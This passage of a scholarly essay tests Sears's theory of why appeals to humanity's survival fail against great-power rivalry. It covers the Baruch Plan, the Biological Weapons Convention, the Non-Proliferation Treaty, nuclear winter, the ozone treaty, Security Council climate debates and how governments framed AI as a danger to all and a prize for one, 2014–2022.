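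The leaders' beliefs mattered at almost every stage. Churchill opposed telling the Russians anything. Roosevelt encouraged Bohr in August and rejected his idea in September. Truman kept up some interest. Dekanozov (1946) reported to Moscow that in November 1946 the American ambassador asked to see Stalin and said that the president cared about atomic control. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely, but it also suggests that neither man necessarily thought an agreement possible, or even desirable. If so, a fairer American plan would probably have failed as well.

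### Sequence, inspection and the veto

In a simpler explanation, the framing hardly matters. The two governments disagreed about whether to destroy the bombs before or after setting up controls, how much inspection to allow, and whether a veto could protect a violator. On this reading, both might have wanted a world without atomic weapons and still failed to agree on a safe way to get there, because neither could trust the other during the transition, when cheating could give either side a decisive advantage.

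Part of this must be right, because a government that cared only about humanity would still want to know that the other side was not hiding bombs. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called inspection "the basic issue" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, and the Soviet proposal was very weak on it.

Tracing all three disputes to rivalry, on the grounds that the order of steps matters only to someone who expects to be cheated, would turn any failed negotiation into evidence for Sears. The two governments' actions and writings outside the talks are more useful evidence. In his telegram, Smith called Gromyko's plan "thoroughly disingenuous" and warned that Moscow was trying to seize the moral leadership on the atomic question. He suggested that Washington win it back by offering to discuss the control of all weapons. He was treating the appeal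 to humanity as something for the two powers to compete over. Meanwhile Moscow kept working on its bomb and Washington kept enlarging its arsenal. The disputes over terms explain where the talks broke down, but rivalry better explains why neither government seems to have looked very hard for other terms.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov, who studied the same debates, blame the state system itself. They argue that sovereign states assume the future has no end, so a warning that humanity's time may run out calls their legitimacy into question. This may help explain the later Cold War, but it fits 1946 less well, when the United States, the strongest state in the world, proposed, with conditions, to hand a whole industry to an international body.

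### How the bomb became locked in

Sears's theory explains why the attempt failed in 1946, but not why governments never made up for that failure when relations improved. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, offers a two-part explanation.

Part of the difficulty was the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change course only while they know too little about a technology to agree that they should. They disagreed about whether the bomb endangered all humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Walker (2020) calls the kind of resistance to change that followed "nuclear embeddedness" and argues that naming it plainly would make it harder for governments to hide behind vague promises of eventual disarmament.

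Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, finds that between 1945 and about 1960 the dominant view in the nuclear debate was that survival required a new world order. The most radical thinking therefore came before governments had built large arsenals or hydrogen bombs, and long before anyone understood what a nuclear war could do to the climate. Deudney adds that people close to armies and states mostly disagreed, and that their view shaped policy. So the missing agreement was among governments, which is where Sears would look for it. The early warnings were also partly forecasts. When Bohr arrived at Los Alamos in 1943, nobody could be sure the bomb would be big enough to change the world, and his first serious question about it was "Is it really big enough?"

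The article also argues that the risk of relying on nuclear deterrence accumulates over time. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but far more destructive. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. A leader who serves four years faces a risk of about 4 per cent and enjoys whatever peace deterrence brings. Over thirty years the risk is about 26 per cent, over a century 63 per cent, and over three centuries 95 per cent. Nobody knows the true annual figure, but any constant risk adds up in this way. Deterrence may therefore look reasonable to each generation even though it is likely to end in war eventually.

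The article calls this a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which rare disasters get less attention than they deserve. Few people alive have experienced nuclear war, so the danger isn't vivid. Most of the expected harm also falls on other countries and on people not yet born, who have no say. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, made much the same case in an earlier paper, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*. Rendall argues that if deterrence does not prevent wars, it is foolish to perpetuate it, and if it does, the living are exploiting their descendants.

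When the Cold War ended, Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals substantially and even became partial allies, as Deudney notes, but they did not give up nuclear weapons. If rivalry were the whole problem, they should have come closer to doing so. The lock-in argument can fill this gap in Sears's account, because the benefits of deterrence and the institutions built around it outlasted the rivalry. It also makes the failure of 1946 look more serious, since that was probably the last time abolition would have meant dismantling so little.

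The article extends all this to AI only as a possibility. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of existential risk, distinguishes a state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from a transition risk, which ends once the world is safely through some change. Nuclear deterrence is a state risk. Many people regard superintelligence as a transition risk, which ends if developers work out how to make such a system do what they intend. According to the article, the division may not be so neat. Making AI safe might be slow and messy, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last. The risk could then seem low in any given year while the cumulative risk kept growing.

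It also borrows an image from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung pays five times as much as the one below, except the top one, which blows up and kills everyone. Nobody knows where the top is. A company that gives little weight to the future may always think one more rung is worth climbing.

The parallel between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on who would suffer the consequences. Deterrence is tempting partly because a nuclear catastrophe will probably fall on later generations. If superintelligence is only years away, as many of the people building it believe, the leaders who take the risk will face the result themselves, and should have more reason for caution than their predecessors had with the bomb. Their reasons to keep developing AI would be the money, the low apparent risk of each step, and the fear that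 a rival will continue if they stop.

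## Biological weapons, ozone and other cases of agreement

Twenty-two years after the United Nations voted on the Baruch Plan, Britain made a more limited proposal. On 6 August 1968 Frederick Mulley, a British minister, gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on microbiological warfare, which appears in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. It proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). Until then diplomats had mostly dealt with germs and poison gas together, as in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of either in war but does not ban making or storing them. Britain's draft convention would also ban producing and possessing biological agents, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

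The proposal was easier to accept because it left out gas, which armies wanted to keep. Even so, American delegates at first wanted to delay any drafting until a working group had studied whether a ban could be verified. By November 1969 only Canada had come out in support.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American work to defensive research and backed the British draft. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) warned that germ warfare could cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Here the leader of a great power used the humanity framing while giving up a whole arsenal, without waiting for his rival to do the same. The case would be one of the clearest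 successes on Sears's list if speeches were good evidence of motive.

The secret papers from the month before give different reasons. In a summary for a review meeting on 30 October, National Security Council staff wrote that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but that nobody could predict its effects or confine them to the target. An attack would take so long to detect that retaliation in kind would come too late to matter. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make biological ones redundant. Lethal biological weapons therefore had "no clearly defined military utility", and keeping a full capability would cause unacceptable political damage. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured defensive research only. The staff considered mass death only as the result of a secret attack on the American population.

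Nixon and the staff were both describing how unpredictably germs spread, which meant that they could threaten people everywhere and that a general could not rely on them. Either argument led to the same decision, so the decision alone can't show which one persuaded Nixon.

There were political reasons too. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces the review to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who asked for it in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme. The Vietnam War had made the public more hostile to it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have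 achieved it. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, which suggests they did not believe they had helped save humanity.

The same review's treatment of gas is the best evidence on motive. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and officials agreed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than American ones. Laird's department recommended keeping enough to retaliate. Nixon promised only that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first. Washington therefore kept the weapons its military still had a use for. The comparison isn't perfect, since gas does not cause epidemics and someone who feared for humanity would also have dealt with germs first. But the arguments in the papers are mainly about military value and political damage, and those considerations probably mattered most.

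The staff also noted that biological agents were relatively cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them. Regardless of its leaders' concern for humanity, a state with a large nuclear arsenal had a selfish reason to discourage cheaper weapons that could kill as many people.

### Soviet acceptance and the 1972 treaty

The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko discussed that proposal with the American Secretary of State in New York in 1969, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In 1971 the Soviet government dropped its objection to a separate treaty on biological weapons. Its reasons are harder to trace than the American ones, but a government that was willing to cheat gave up little by agreeing to the treaty.

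The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, as Warrian (2003) notes. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents except in types and quantities they can justify for peaceful or protective purposes. They may study dangerous germs for defence, so compliance depends more on a laboratory's purpose than on its equipment. But the convention has no inspectors to check that purpose. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto any action.

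The United States had refused very similar terms for the atomic bomb in 1946. It could accept them for biological weapons in 1972 because it had already decided that it did not need those weapons, and it would still have nuclear ones if the Soviet Union cheated. Nixon (1969) assured Americans in a written statement that the policy would not leave them open to surprise by an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints". *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) attributes the convention's flaws to compromises that the great powers made for their own security.

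The treaty also required almost no new sacrifice from the United States, which had ended its offensive programme years before ratifying, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*. Even so, a Senate investigation found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order.

### Belfield's objection

Belfield doubts that the convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme ever. Belfield adds that no other programme had a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Wampler describes the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk as the deadliest accident in any Cold War biological weapons programme.

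The Soviet program also complicates the argument that biological weapons were simply useless. American officials judged them redundant beside nuclear weapons, but Soviet officials, who also had plenty of nuclear weapons, evidently saw some use for them. Low military value can explain why Washington stopped its program, but not why Moscow continued.

Rivalry probably contributed to the cheating. Wampler writes that Soviet officials suspected the United States had never given up its programme. They had some grounds, since defensive research can hide offensive work and a retired head of the American programme had argued in 1964 that germs could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, found that American intelligence had also used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. The two governments had signed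 a treaty "for the sake of all mankind", in the words of its preamble, but parts of each still treated germs as a matter of competition.

Recoding the convention as a failure would reduce Sears's successes from four in ten to three in ten. It would weaken his three detailed case studies more, because the convention is the only success among them. Without a success to compare with atomic energy and AI, a researcher could find rivalry in every case and still not know whether it caused the failures.

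How the recoded case bears on rivalry depends on what Soviet leaders intended in 1972. If they sincerely accepted the ban and changed course later, great-power consensus is not enough to keep people safe. If they always planned to cheat, there was never a consensus, which fits Sears's theory but makes a signature poor evidence of consensus in other cases. Inferring bad faith from the cheating itself would be circular, so deciding between these explanations would require Soviet records from before the signing.

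The best reply to Belfield is that agreeing on a norm and complying with it are different outcomes, with different causes. The convention has done well at securing agreement. It had 189 members by May 2025 (Lele, 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*), and governments broadly agree that nobody should have these weapons. Moscow hid its programme instead of defending it, which suggests that even a violator expected some harm from being caught. Sears's theory can then explain why the great powers agreed, while compliance depends on other things, such as whether anyone inspects the laboratories.

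This reply saves the theory by narrowing its claim. Sears required the response to reduce the danger, and a norm does that only if people follow it. The ban may well have deterred other countries from starting programmes. But it also made officials in Britain and the United States feel they could cut spending on biological defence, just as the Soviet programme was growing. The world may not have been safer from biological weapons in 1980 than in 1970.

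Rivalry alone doesn't easily explain the later history. After the Cold War, governments had their best chance to add inspections. Experts studied verification from 1992 to 1994, and negotiators then worked on a protocol until 2001, as the records at CBW Events show. In July of that year the administration of George W. Bush rejected it. Its officials doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and worried about exposing defensive research and companies' confidential information. Fear of a rival great power was not among the main reasons. Rivalry has since returned. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article on the treaty's recent politics, describes a dispute between Moscow and Washington over compliance since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A new working group began meeting in 2023, but the convention still has no system of monitoring and enforcement, a weakness that Paxton and Yassif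 stress.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

According to the Nixon Library's *November 24, 1969*, Nixon signed the American ratification of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that day. He renounced biological weapons the next day. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. In exchange, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the countries that already have nuclear weapons promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

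The great powers conceded little for this. They kept their weapons, set themselves no deadline for giving them up, and mainly lost the freedom to pass them to allies. That freedom mattered to Washington, which had considered putting nuclear weapons on ships it would share with its allies. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls great fear at the time that Germany might want a bomb of its own. Moscow had at least as much reason to fear a German bomb, so the two rivals shared an interest in preventing one.

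The preamble to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cites the devastation that nuclear war would bring to all mankind. If that fear had determined the treaty's terms, they would have applied equally to every country. Instead, the treaty lets a privileged group keep nuclear weapons, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention, as the Virtual Biosecurity Center notes, allows no such exception. Countries have argued over this inequality ever since. Arguello (2014) describes nuclear-armed states and their allies pressing for more non-proliferation while most other countries demand the promised disarmament.

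The treaty has still probably made everyone safer, since each additional nuclear power is another government that could start a nuclear war. By Sears's standard, it is at least a partial success. The humanity framing helped to justify it, but the superpowers had enough reason to want it anyway, and their nuclear rivalry continued under the treaty.

### The nuclear-winter warnings of 1983

In 1983 a group of American scientists that included the astronomer Carl Sagan published the calculations behind the idea of nuclear winter, the cold that smoke from fires in a nuclear war could cause. It might ruin harvests even in countries that no bomb had hit. Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions with their own models.

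No government signed a treaty about nuclear winter. The case for calling the warnings about it a success rests on what came later, especially the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. These were usable weapons, but they carried only a small share of each side's warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who signed the treaty, said years afterwards that the research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. This is better evidence than a speech made during negotiations, but still a politician's later account of his own motives. Gorbachev also had a failing economy and an expensive arms race to worry about.

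Nuclear winter is unusual because even the national framing favours restraint. If the smoke is bad enough, a country that destroys its enemy in a perfect first strike will starve anyway. A leader who cares only about the nation then has a reason to want smaller arsenals on both sides, or at least to avoid targeting cities. Leaders in such a case can agree without putting humanity first, as long as they believe the science, which some researchers and officials disputed from the start.

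### The ozone layer

Of these agreements, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 most clearly made people safer. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to halve production of the main gases, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Every country eventually joined, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

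The cost of limiting the gases was modest. Fairly few companies made them, and the largest American producer, DuPont, came to support international limits as it worked on substitutes. American officials expected the benefits, above all fewer skin cancers, to far outweigh the cost. The protocol also restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Poorer countries later received money to help them switch.

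The hardest bargaining over ozone was between two allies, the United States and the European Community, who disagreed about whose industry would bear the costs. An exception for factories it was already building was enough to bring in the Soviet Union. Military leaders did not think a lead in refrigerants would decide a war. The warning that ozone loss endangered people everywhere did prompt governments to act, so the humanity framing had more influence here than it had on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but there was no serious national framing competing with it. The ozone agreement fits Sears's claim that the great powers can agree when rivalry is absent, but it offers almost no evidence about how they might agree despite rivalry.

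## Climate change as a threat to humanity

The climate problem began much as the ozone problem did, with scientists warning that gases from ordinary industry could harm people everywhere. In 1992, five years after the Montreal Protocol, governments adopted the Framework Convention on Climate Change, and they have negotiated under it ever since. The convention has worked far less well than the protocol. *Breaking the Impasse* (Farrell 2014), a study of whether security language could end the deadlock, puts the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 at 45 per cent above their 1990 level, and they have risen further since. Sears counted both global warming and the later climate emergency as failures, but did not study either closely. It is less obvious that rivalry was to blame in these cases, because nobody was building a weapon.

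### From the first debate to the climate emergency

In April 2007 Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to call the Council's first debate on climate change. More than 50 delegations spoke. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007), the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, called the issue one of collective security rather than narrow national security. France described climate change as the "number one threat to mankind", according to a summary the United Nations (2007) published that June. Papua New Guinea's delegate, speaking for the Pacific islands, said climate change threatened the islands no less than guns and bombs threatened large nations.

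These speakers called climate change a threat to humanity, but they asked for very little. Papua New Guinea wanted the Council to keep the subject under review. Congo wanted it to sound an alarm and leave the details to others. Both requests fall far short of the extraordinary measures that Sears's definition requires a speaker to propose.

Even so, many governments objected. China's delegate said the Council lacked the expertise and broad participation that climate decisions required. Pakistan, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on UN bodies in which every country has a seat. The main division was between richer and poorer countries, and China sided with the poorer ones.

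In the following years the Council passed resolutions that mentioned the effects of warming in specific places, such as Iraq and several African countries, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*. Outside the Council, the language became much stronger. In 2019 the British House of Commons and the European Parliament both declared a climate emergency. Britain then adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. This was a serious commitment, but it gave the country 31 years to meet it, whereas governments that declare an emergency over a war or an epidemic usually act within days.

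By then, many government agencies and international institutions had already called climate change a security issue, as Martin points out in *Climate Change and Global Security*. But they did not treat it like other security issues. *Emergency measures* finds that key participants in the war on terror understood and addressed climate change and terrorism in radically different ways.

### The veto of December 2021

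In 2021 Ireland and Niger drafted a UN Security Council resolution asking the secretary-general to make climate risks a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. It would not have cut anyone's emissions. The American delegate called it "modest". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, thought its main purpose was symbolic, to put climate firmly on the Council's agenda as an earlier resolution had done for women, peace and security.

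China, India and Russia objected to the draft resolution before it came to a vote. Security Council Report (2021), which follows the Council's work, describes their joint complaint that a group of countries would be imposing its position on everyone else. The sponsors met Russian diplomats several times from 30 November to 3 December, and apparently met all three objectors on 6 December, without success. On 13 December twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote vetoed the draft, which had 113 co-sponsors among the UN's 193 members.

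The three governments gave different reasons, recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. Vassily Nebenzia, for Russia, said the draft would distract attention from the real causes of conflict, and complained that Western countries dominated the Council. Russia also feared that others could use climate as a pretext to put any country on the Council's agenda, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. The fear had some basis, because the Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, but Russia's income from oil and gas gave it another reason to object.

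India's delegate, T.S. Tirumurti, suspected rich countries of trying to evade their obligations under the climate treaty. He wanted them to provide $1 trillion in climate finance, and said the Council neither worked by consensus nor reflected the interests of developing countries. Zhang Jun, for China, warned against the "securitization of climate issues", a rare case of a diplomat using the theory's own term to reject a securitizing move. He said the draft could give developed countries new excuses to shirk their historical responsibilities.

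Of the three countries' reasons, Russia's look most like great-power rivalry. India and China were arguing mainly about money and blame, and their suspicion had some basis. Farrell wrote in 2014 that security language could shift attention to today's large emitters, including China and India, and so weaken the principle that countries with larger past emissions owe more. China might also have joined the veto if it had seen the vote chiefly as a contest with Washington. The Wire notes that China had previously used its veto on subjects that set it against the United States and the West, whereas many developing countries backed this draft.

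Some supporters had doubts too. Kenya voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it. Its delegate said some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed a retreat from rich countries' commitments at the Glasgow climate conference the month before. France, which had spoken of a threat to mankind in 2007, did not co-sponsor it either. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, France worried that a Russian veto would set back the Council's climate discussions.

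### How much of the failure rivalry explains

The veto does little to explain why emissions kept rising, because power stations would have burned just as much coal the next day if Russia had abstained.

The timing is a bigger problem for Sears's theory. Relations among the great powers were probably calmer from 1990 to 2010 than at any other time since 1945. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and China was joining the world economy. If rivalry had been the main obstacle, those years should have been the best chance for restraint, but emissions rose by 45 per cent over the period.

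The costs of cutting emissions explain countries' limited action better than rivalry does. Suppose a country suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage. For every $100 of damage it prevents by cutting emissions, it saves itself only $10, and other countries get the rest. If it considers only its own interests, it will make the cuts that cost less than $10 for every $100 of damage prevented, and hope that others do more. It would have the same incentive if every other country were a close ally.

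Delay weakens the incentive further. Farrell notes that regular elections discourage politicians from accepting large immediate costs for ill-defined benefits in the distant future. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide people release dissolves over 20 to 200 years, and the rest can remain for far longer. Today's voters would therefore pay for emissions cuts that mainly help people not yet born.

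The same persistence contributes to the dispute over who should pay. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrial countries, which by the time Farrell wrote produced about 40 per cent of emissions. Those countries could correctly say that they could not solve the problem alone, and developing countries could correctly answer that the industrial countries had been emitting greenhouse gases since the industrial revolution and had grown rich by doing it. Enforcement was also weak. Canada accepted a target, missed it and withdrew from the protocol, even though it was not competing with any great power.

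Some defenders of fossil fuels also make security claims. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, identify the argument that climate policy, rather than climate change, threatens the survival of a way of life that depends on these fuels. This argument fits neither of Sears's framings, because people can make it without fearing for humanity or for their country's position against a rival. Sears's condition about powerful domestic actors does cover oil and coal companies. But if those companies can block climate action without appealing to a foreign rival, rivalry isn't needed to explain the result.

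Rivalry did have some effect. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that bound rich countries but not developing ones, partly for fear of losing industry to countries such as China. But in 2014 Washington and Beijing announced climate targets together, although they were already at odds over the South China Sea, and this helped produce the Paris Agreement a year later. That agreement lets each country choose its own target, roughly as one would expect when the main obstacle is cost.

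Rivalry therefore probably explains much of Russia's veto but only a modest part of the wider failure. Better relations would have made the negotiations easier, but cutting emissions would still have been expensive, and governments would still have argued about who should pay.

### Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation from time

Uchaev and Kvartalnov think the trouble lies in how states understand time. They set out the theory in an article on nuclear weapons, *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (2023), and extended it to climate change in 2024.

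The argument starts with the Middle Ages, when Christian rulers used the approaching end of the world to justify empires. If everyone faces the same end, there is a case for one authority over everyone. Sovereign states gave up this idea and expected to compete with one another indefinitely. Absolutist France and early modern England even banned apocalyptic prophecies. Warning that humanity's time may run out brings back the idea of a common fate, and with it the case for an authority above the state.

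One resulting prediction is that people who take the possible end of humanity seriously will want to limit national sovereignty. Another is that as long as states remain sovereign, officials will tend to "eternalize" the danger by treating it as compatible with an endless future.

For the first prediction, they cite the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that nuclear war could end the human race and said that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". They contrast it with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which stresses the weapons' illegality and humanitarian consequences more than extinction, and whose proposals would leave national sovereignty intact.

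Uchaev and Kvartalnov find three kinds of eternalizing in nuclear policy. Some strategists, such as Herman Kahn, denied that a full nuclear war would be catastrophic. Ronald Reagan's administration hoped that missile defence would remove the danger. The third kind is religious, and their example is Vladimir Putin's remark in 2018 that Russians killed in a nuclear attack would go to paradise as martyrs. They accept that Putin's main purpose was to reaffirm deterrence. These examples illustrate the theory more than they prove it, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov call them an initial test.

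Their climate case covers the negotiations of 1987 to 1992, and they again find policymakers inclined to eternalize the threat. The resulting Framework Convention fits that finding. Its preamble reaffirms state sovereignty, and its stated objective includes letting economic development continue in a sustainable way. The Hague declaration of 1989 fits the first prediction. In it, 24 governments called for a UN authority on the atmosphere that could act without unanimous agreement, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China did not sign.

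Climate engineering could become the equivalent of missile defence. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* considers what might happen if governments sprayed sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. They might feel able to keep emitting greenhouse gases, and temperatures could soar if a war or pandemic later interrupted the spraying.

The Cold War was ending between 1987 and 1992, so on Sears's theory the prospects for a climate agreement should have been improving. On Uchaev and Kvartalnov's theory, governments were likely to fail anyway because they were still sovereign states. They did mostly fail, which counts in favour of the explanation from time. But many of the same governments agreed in the same period to phase out the gases that destroy ozone. The most obvious difference is that those gases were cheap to replace and fossil fuels were not. Uchaev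 and Kvartalnov could reply that a danger with a cheap remedy never made anyone doubt humanity's future, but then cost still decides the outcome.

Eternalizing is also harder to identify in responses to climate change than in responses to nuclear war. Most climate scientists expect severe and lasting harm rather than human extinction, so an official who assumes that humanity will survive may be right. The Pacific islands, some of which could lose most of their territory, appealed to the system of states rather than turning against it. In 2007 they asked the Security Council to consider what losing land would mean for their sovereignty.

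### What AI has in common with climate change

The companies and countries that develop AI get most of the benefits early, while everyone would share the harm if AI went badly wrong. The same is true of burning coal. In both cases, profitable industries have reason to resist limits. A halt to AI development would also seem unfair to countries that are behind, because it would leave today's leaders ahead. Those countries could object much as India objected to phasing out coal in 2021.

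AI negotiators would lack the scientific agreement that climate negotiators had. In 2007 Slovakia's foreign minister told the Security Council that the leading scientists agreed that humans were influencing the climate. Experts on AI still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The climate case suggests that resolving that disagreement would help less than one might hope.

AI also has much greater military value than carbon emissions. Many officials expect a lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage over rivals, which they do not expect from emitting more carbon dioxide. Rivalry is therefore likely to matter much more for AI than it has for climate.

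The most hopeful difference between AI and climate change is the number of actors. Nearly every person and business on earth uses fossil fuels, and the United States and China together produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide. A halt to training frontier AI (systems more capable than any that exist) would directly bind perhaps a dozen companies, which depend on advanced chips from even fewer manufacturers. Most of the companies are American or Chinese, so those two governments could settle most of the terms between them. People could also keep using the AI they already have, whereas a serious climate agreement means replacing power stations, vehicles and furnaces. The advantage of having few actors will probably shrink as computing gets cheaper and more groups can afford to train such systems.

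A halt to AI development would also need much stricter compliance than emissions cuts do. If countries responsible for 90 per cent of emissions cut them to zero, they would prevent most future warming, even if the rest did nothing. But a single AI developer might still build the system everyone feared, even if nine out of ten stopped. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the atomic bomb in 1946.

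## AI as a danger to all and a prize for one

People who fear superintelligence and people who want to win a race to it mostly agree about how powerful it would be. A system that could defeat any army would threaten everyone if nobody could control it, but a government that did control it would have power over all the others. In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the danger to a wide audience, Nick Bostrom argued that such a system might destroy humanity by default, and that the first project to build one might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. An official who accepted both arguments could want either to stop the technology or to own it.

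### Warnings and national plans, 2014 to 2022

The early warnings came mostly from outside government. In 2014 Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on dangers to humanity, published an open letter that Musk, Stephen Hawking and thousands of others signed. The signatories asked for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial but did not ask any government to restrict the technology. The letter therefore fell short of a securitizing move, which requires a demand for extraordinary measures.

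That July, AI researchers published another letter, which called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. They were worried about an arms race in cheap autonomous weapons rather than about superintelligence.

Treaties on superintelligence got little attention. *Optimising society to constrain risk of war*, an essay in favour of such a treaty, notes that Bostrom considered the idea only briefly. It also quotes a 2017 recommendation by Allen and Chan that the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the State Department study which uses of AI the United States should seek to restrict by treaty. The proposal was sensible, but it kept the national framing, since the United States would choose the restrictions that suited it.

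In 2017 governments began to describe AI as a prize. In July China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats the plan as a considerable step towards China's goal of becoming a global technology superpower. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) mentions Beijing's domestic regulatory needs as a motive alongside its desire to set the global agenda.

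In September Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He also said, in a less often quoted part of the talk, that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. Russia had no realistic prospect of leading, and Putin was not announcing a policy. But anyone in Washington or Beijing who wanted a bigger budget could cite the remark to argue for one.

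In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that "America's technological predominance" was under threat and that AI was making Russian and Chinese cyberattacks and disinformation more dangerous. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply.

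A later sample of American texts suggests how far apart the two arguments were. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded 25 statements by government bodies, technical organisations and the press, some as late as 2024. The technical organisations mostly presented AI as a threat to humanity, while the government bodies were more concerned with the nation. Among the themes coded, regulation appeared with catastrophe 19 times and with an adversary once, while militarization appeared with an adversary 18 times and never with catastrophe. These counts are small and come from texts the researchers picked, but they fit Sears's picture of two arguments with different remedies.

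### How Sears read the period

Sears counted AI among the failures. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies Sears's theory to a later argument for racing, he found that AI had historically been securitized as a technology for national supremacy. Belfield recalls that Sears was planning a paper on AI and great-power politics, with one scenario about superintelligence and another about a "Doomsday Machine".

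All three of Sears's conditions seem to have favoured the national framing, so this case cannot show which of them mattered. China was catching up with the United States, so the distribution of power was shifting. The people giving the warnings were academics and a few rich businessmen, while the commission had been set up to advise Congress and the president. And there is little sign that any leader of a great power regarded superintelligence as an urgent danger before 2022.

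A more serious difficulty is that Sears's theory is about competition between two framings, and in these years they hardly competed. The national plans dealt with drones, surveillance, factories and software, most of which already existed, while Bostrom was writing about a hypothetical superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even scholars of international relations concentrated overwhelmingly on AI that does specific tasks. An official who thinks superintelligence is science fiction sees no common danger to weigh against the danger from a rival. The warnings may therefore have failed because few people in power believed them, which is a different explanation from rivalry.

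Disbelief and rivalry can also reinforce each other. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* expects the lack of consensus about what AI will do, together with the high political stakes, to impede coordination. While that consensus was missing, governments were setting up offices and budgets to compete over AI. If officials later came to believe in superintelligence, they would already be used to thinking of AI as something to win. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* warns that a cold war over AI could make armed conflict more likely and divert resources from existential risks.

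A better test of Sears's theory would be whether governments that did believe in the danger would race anyway. Nobody could observe this before 2022, but we can work out what such governments would have reason to do.

### A simple model of a race

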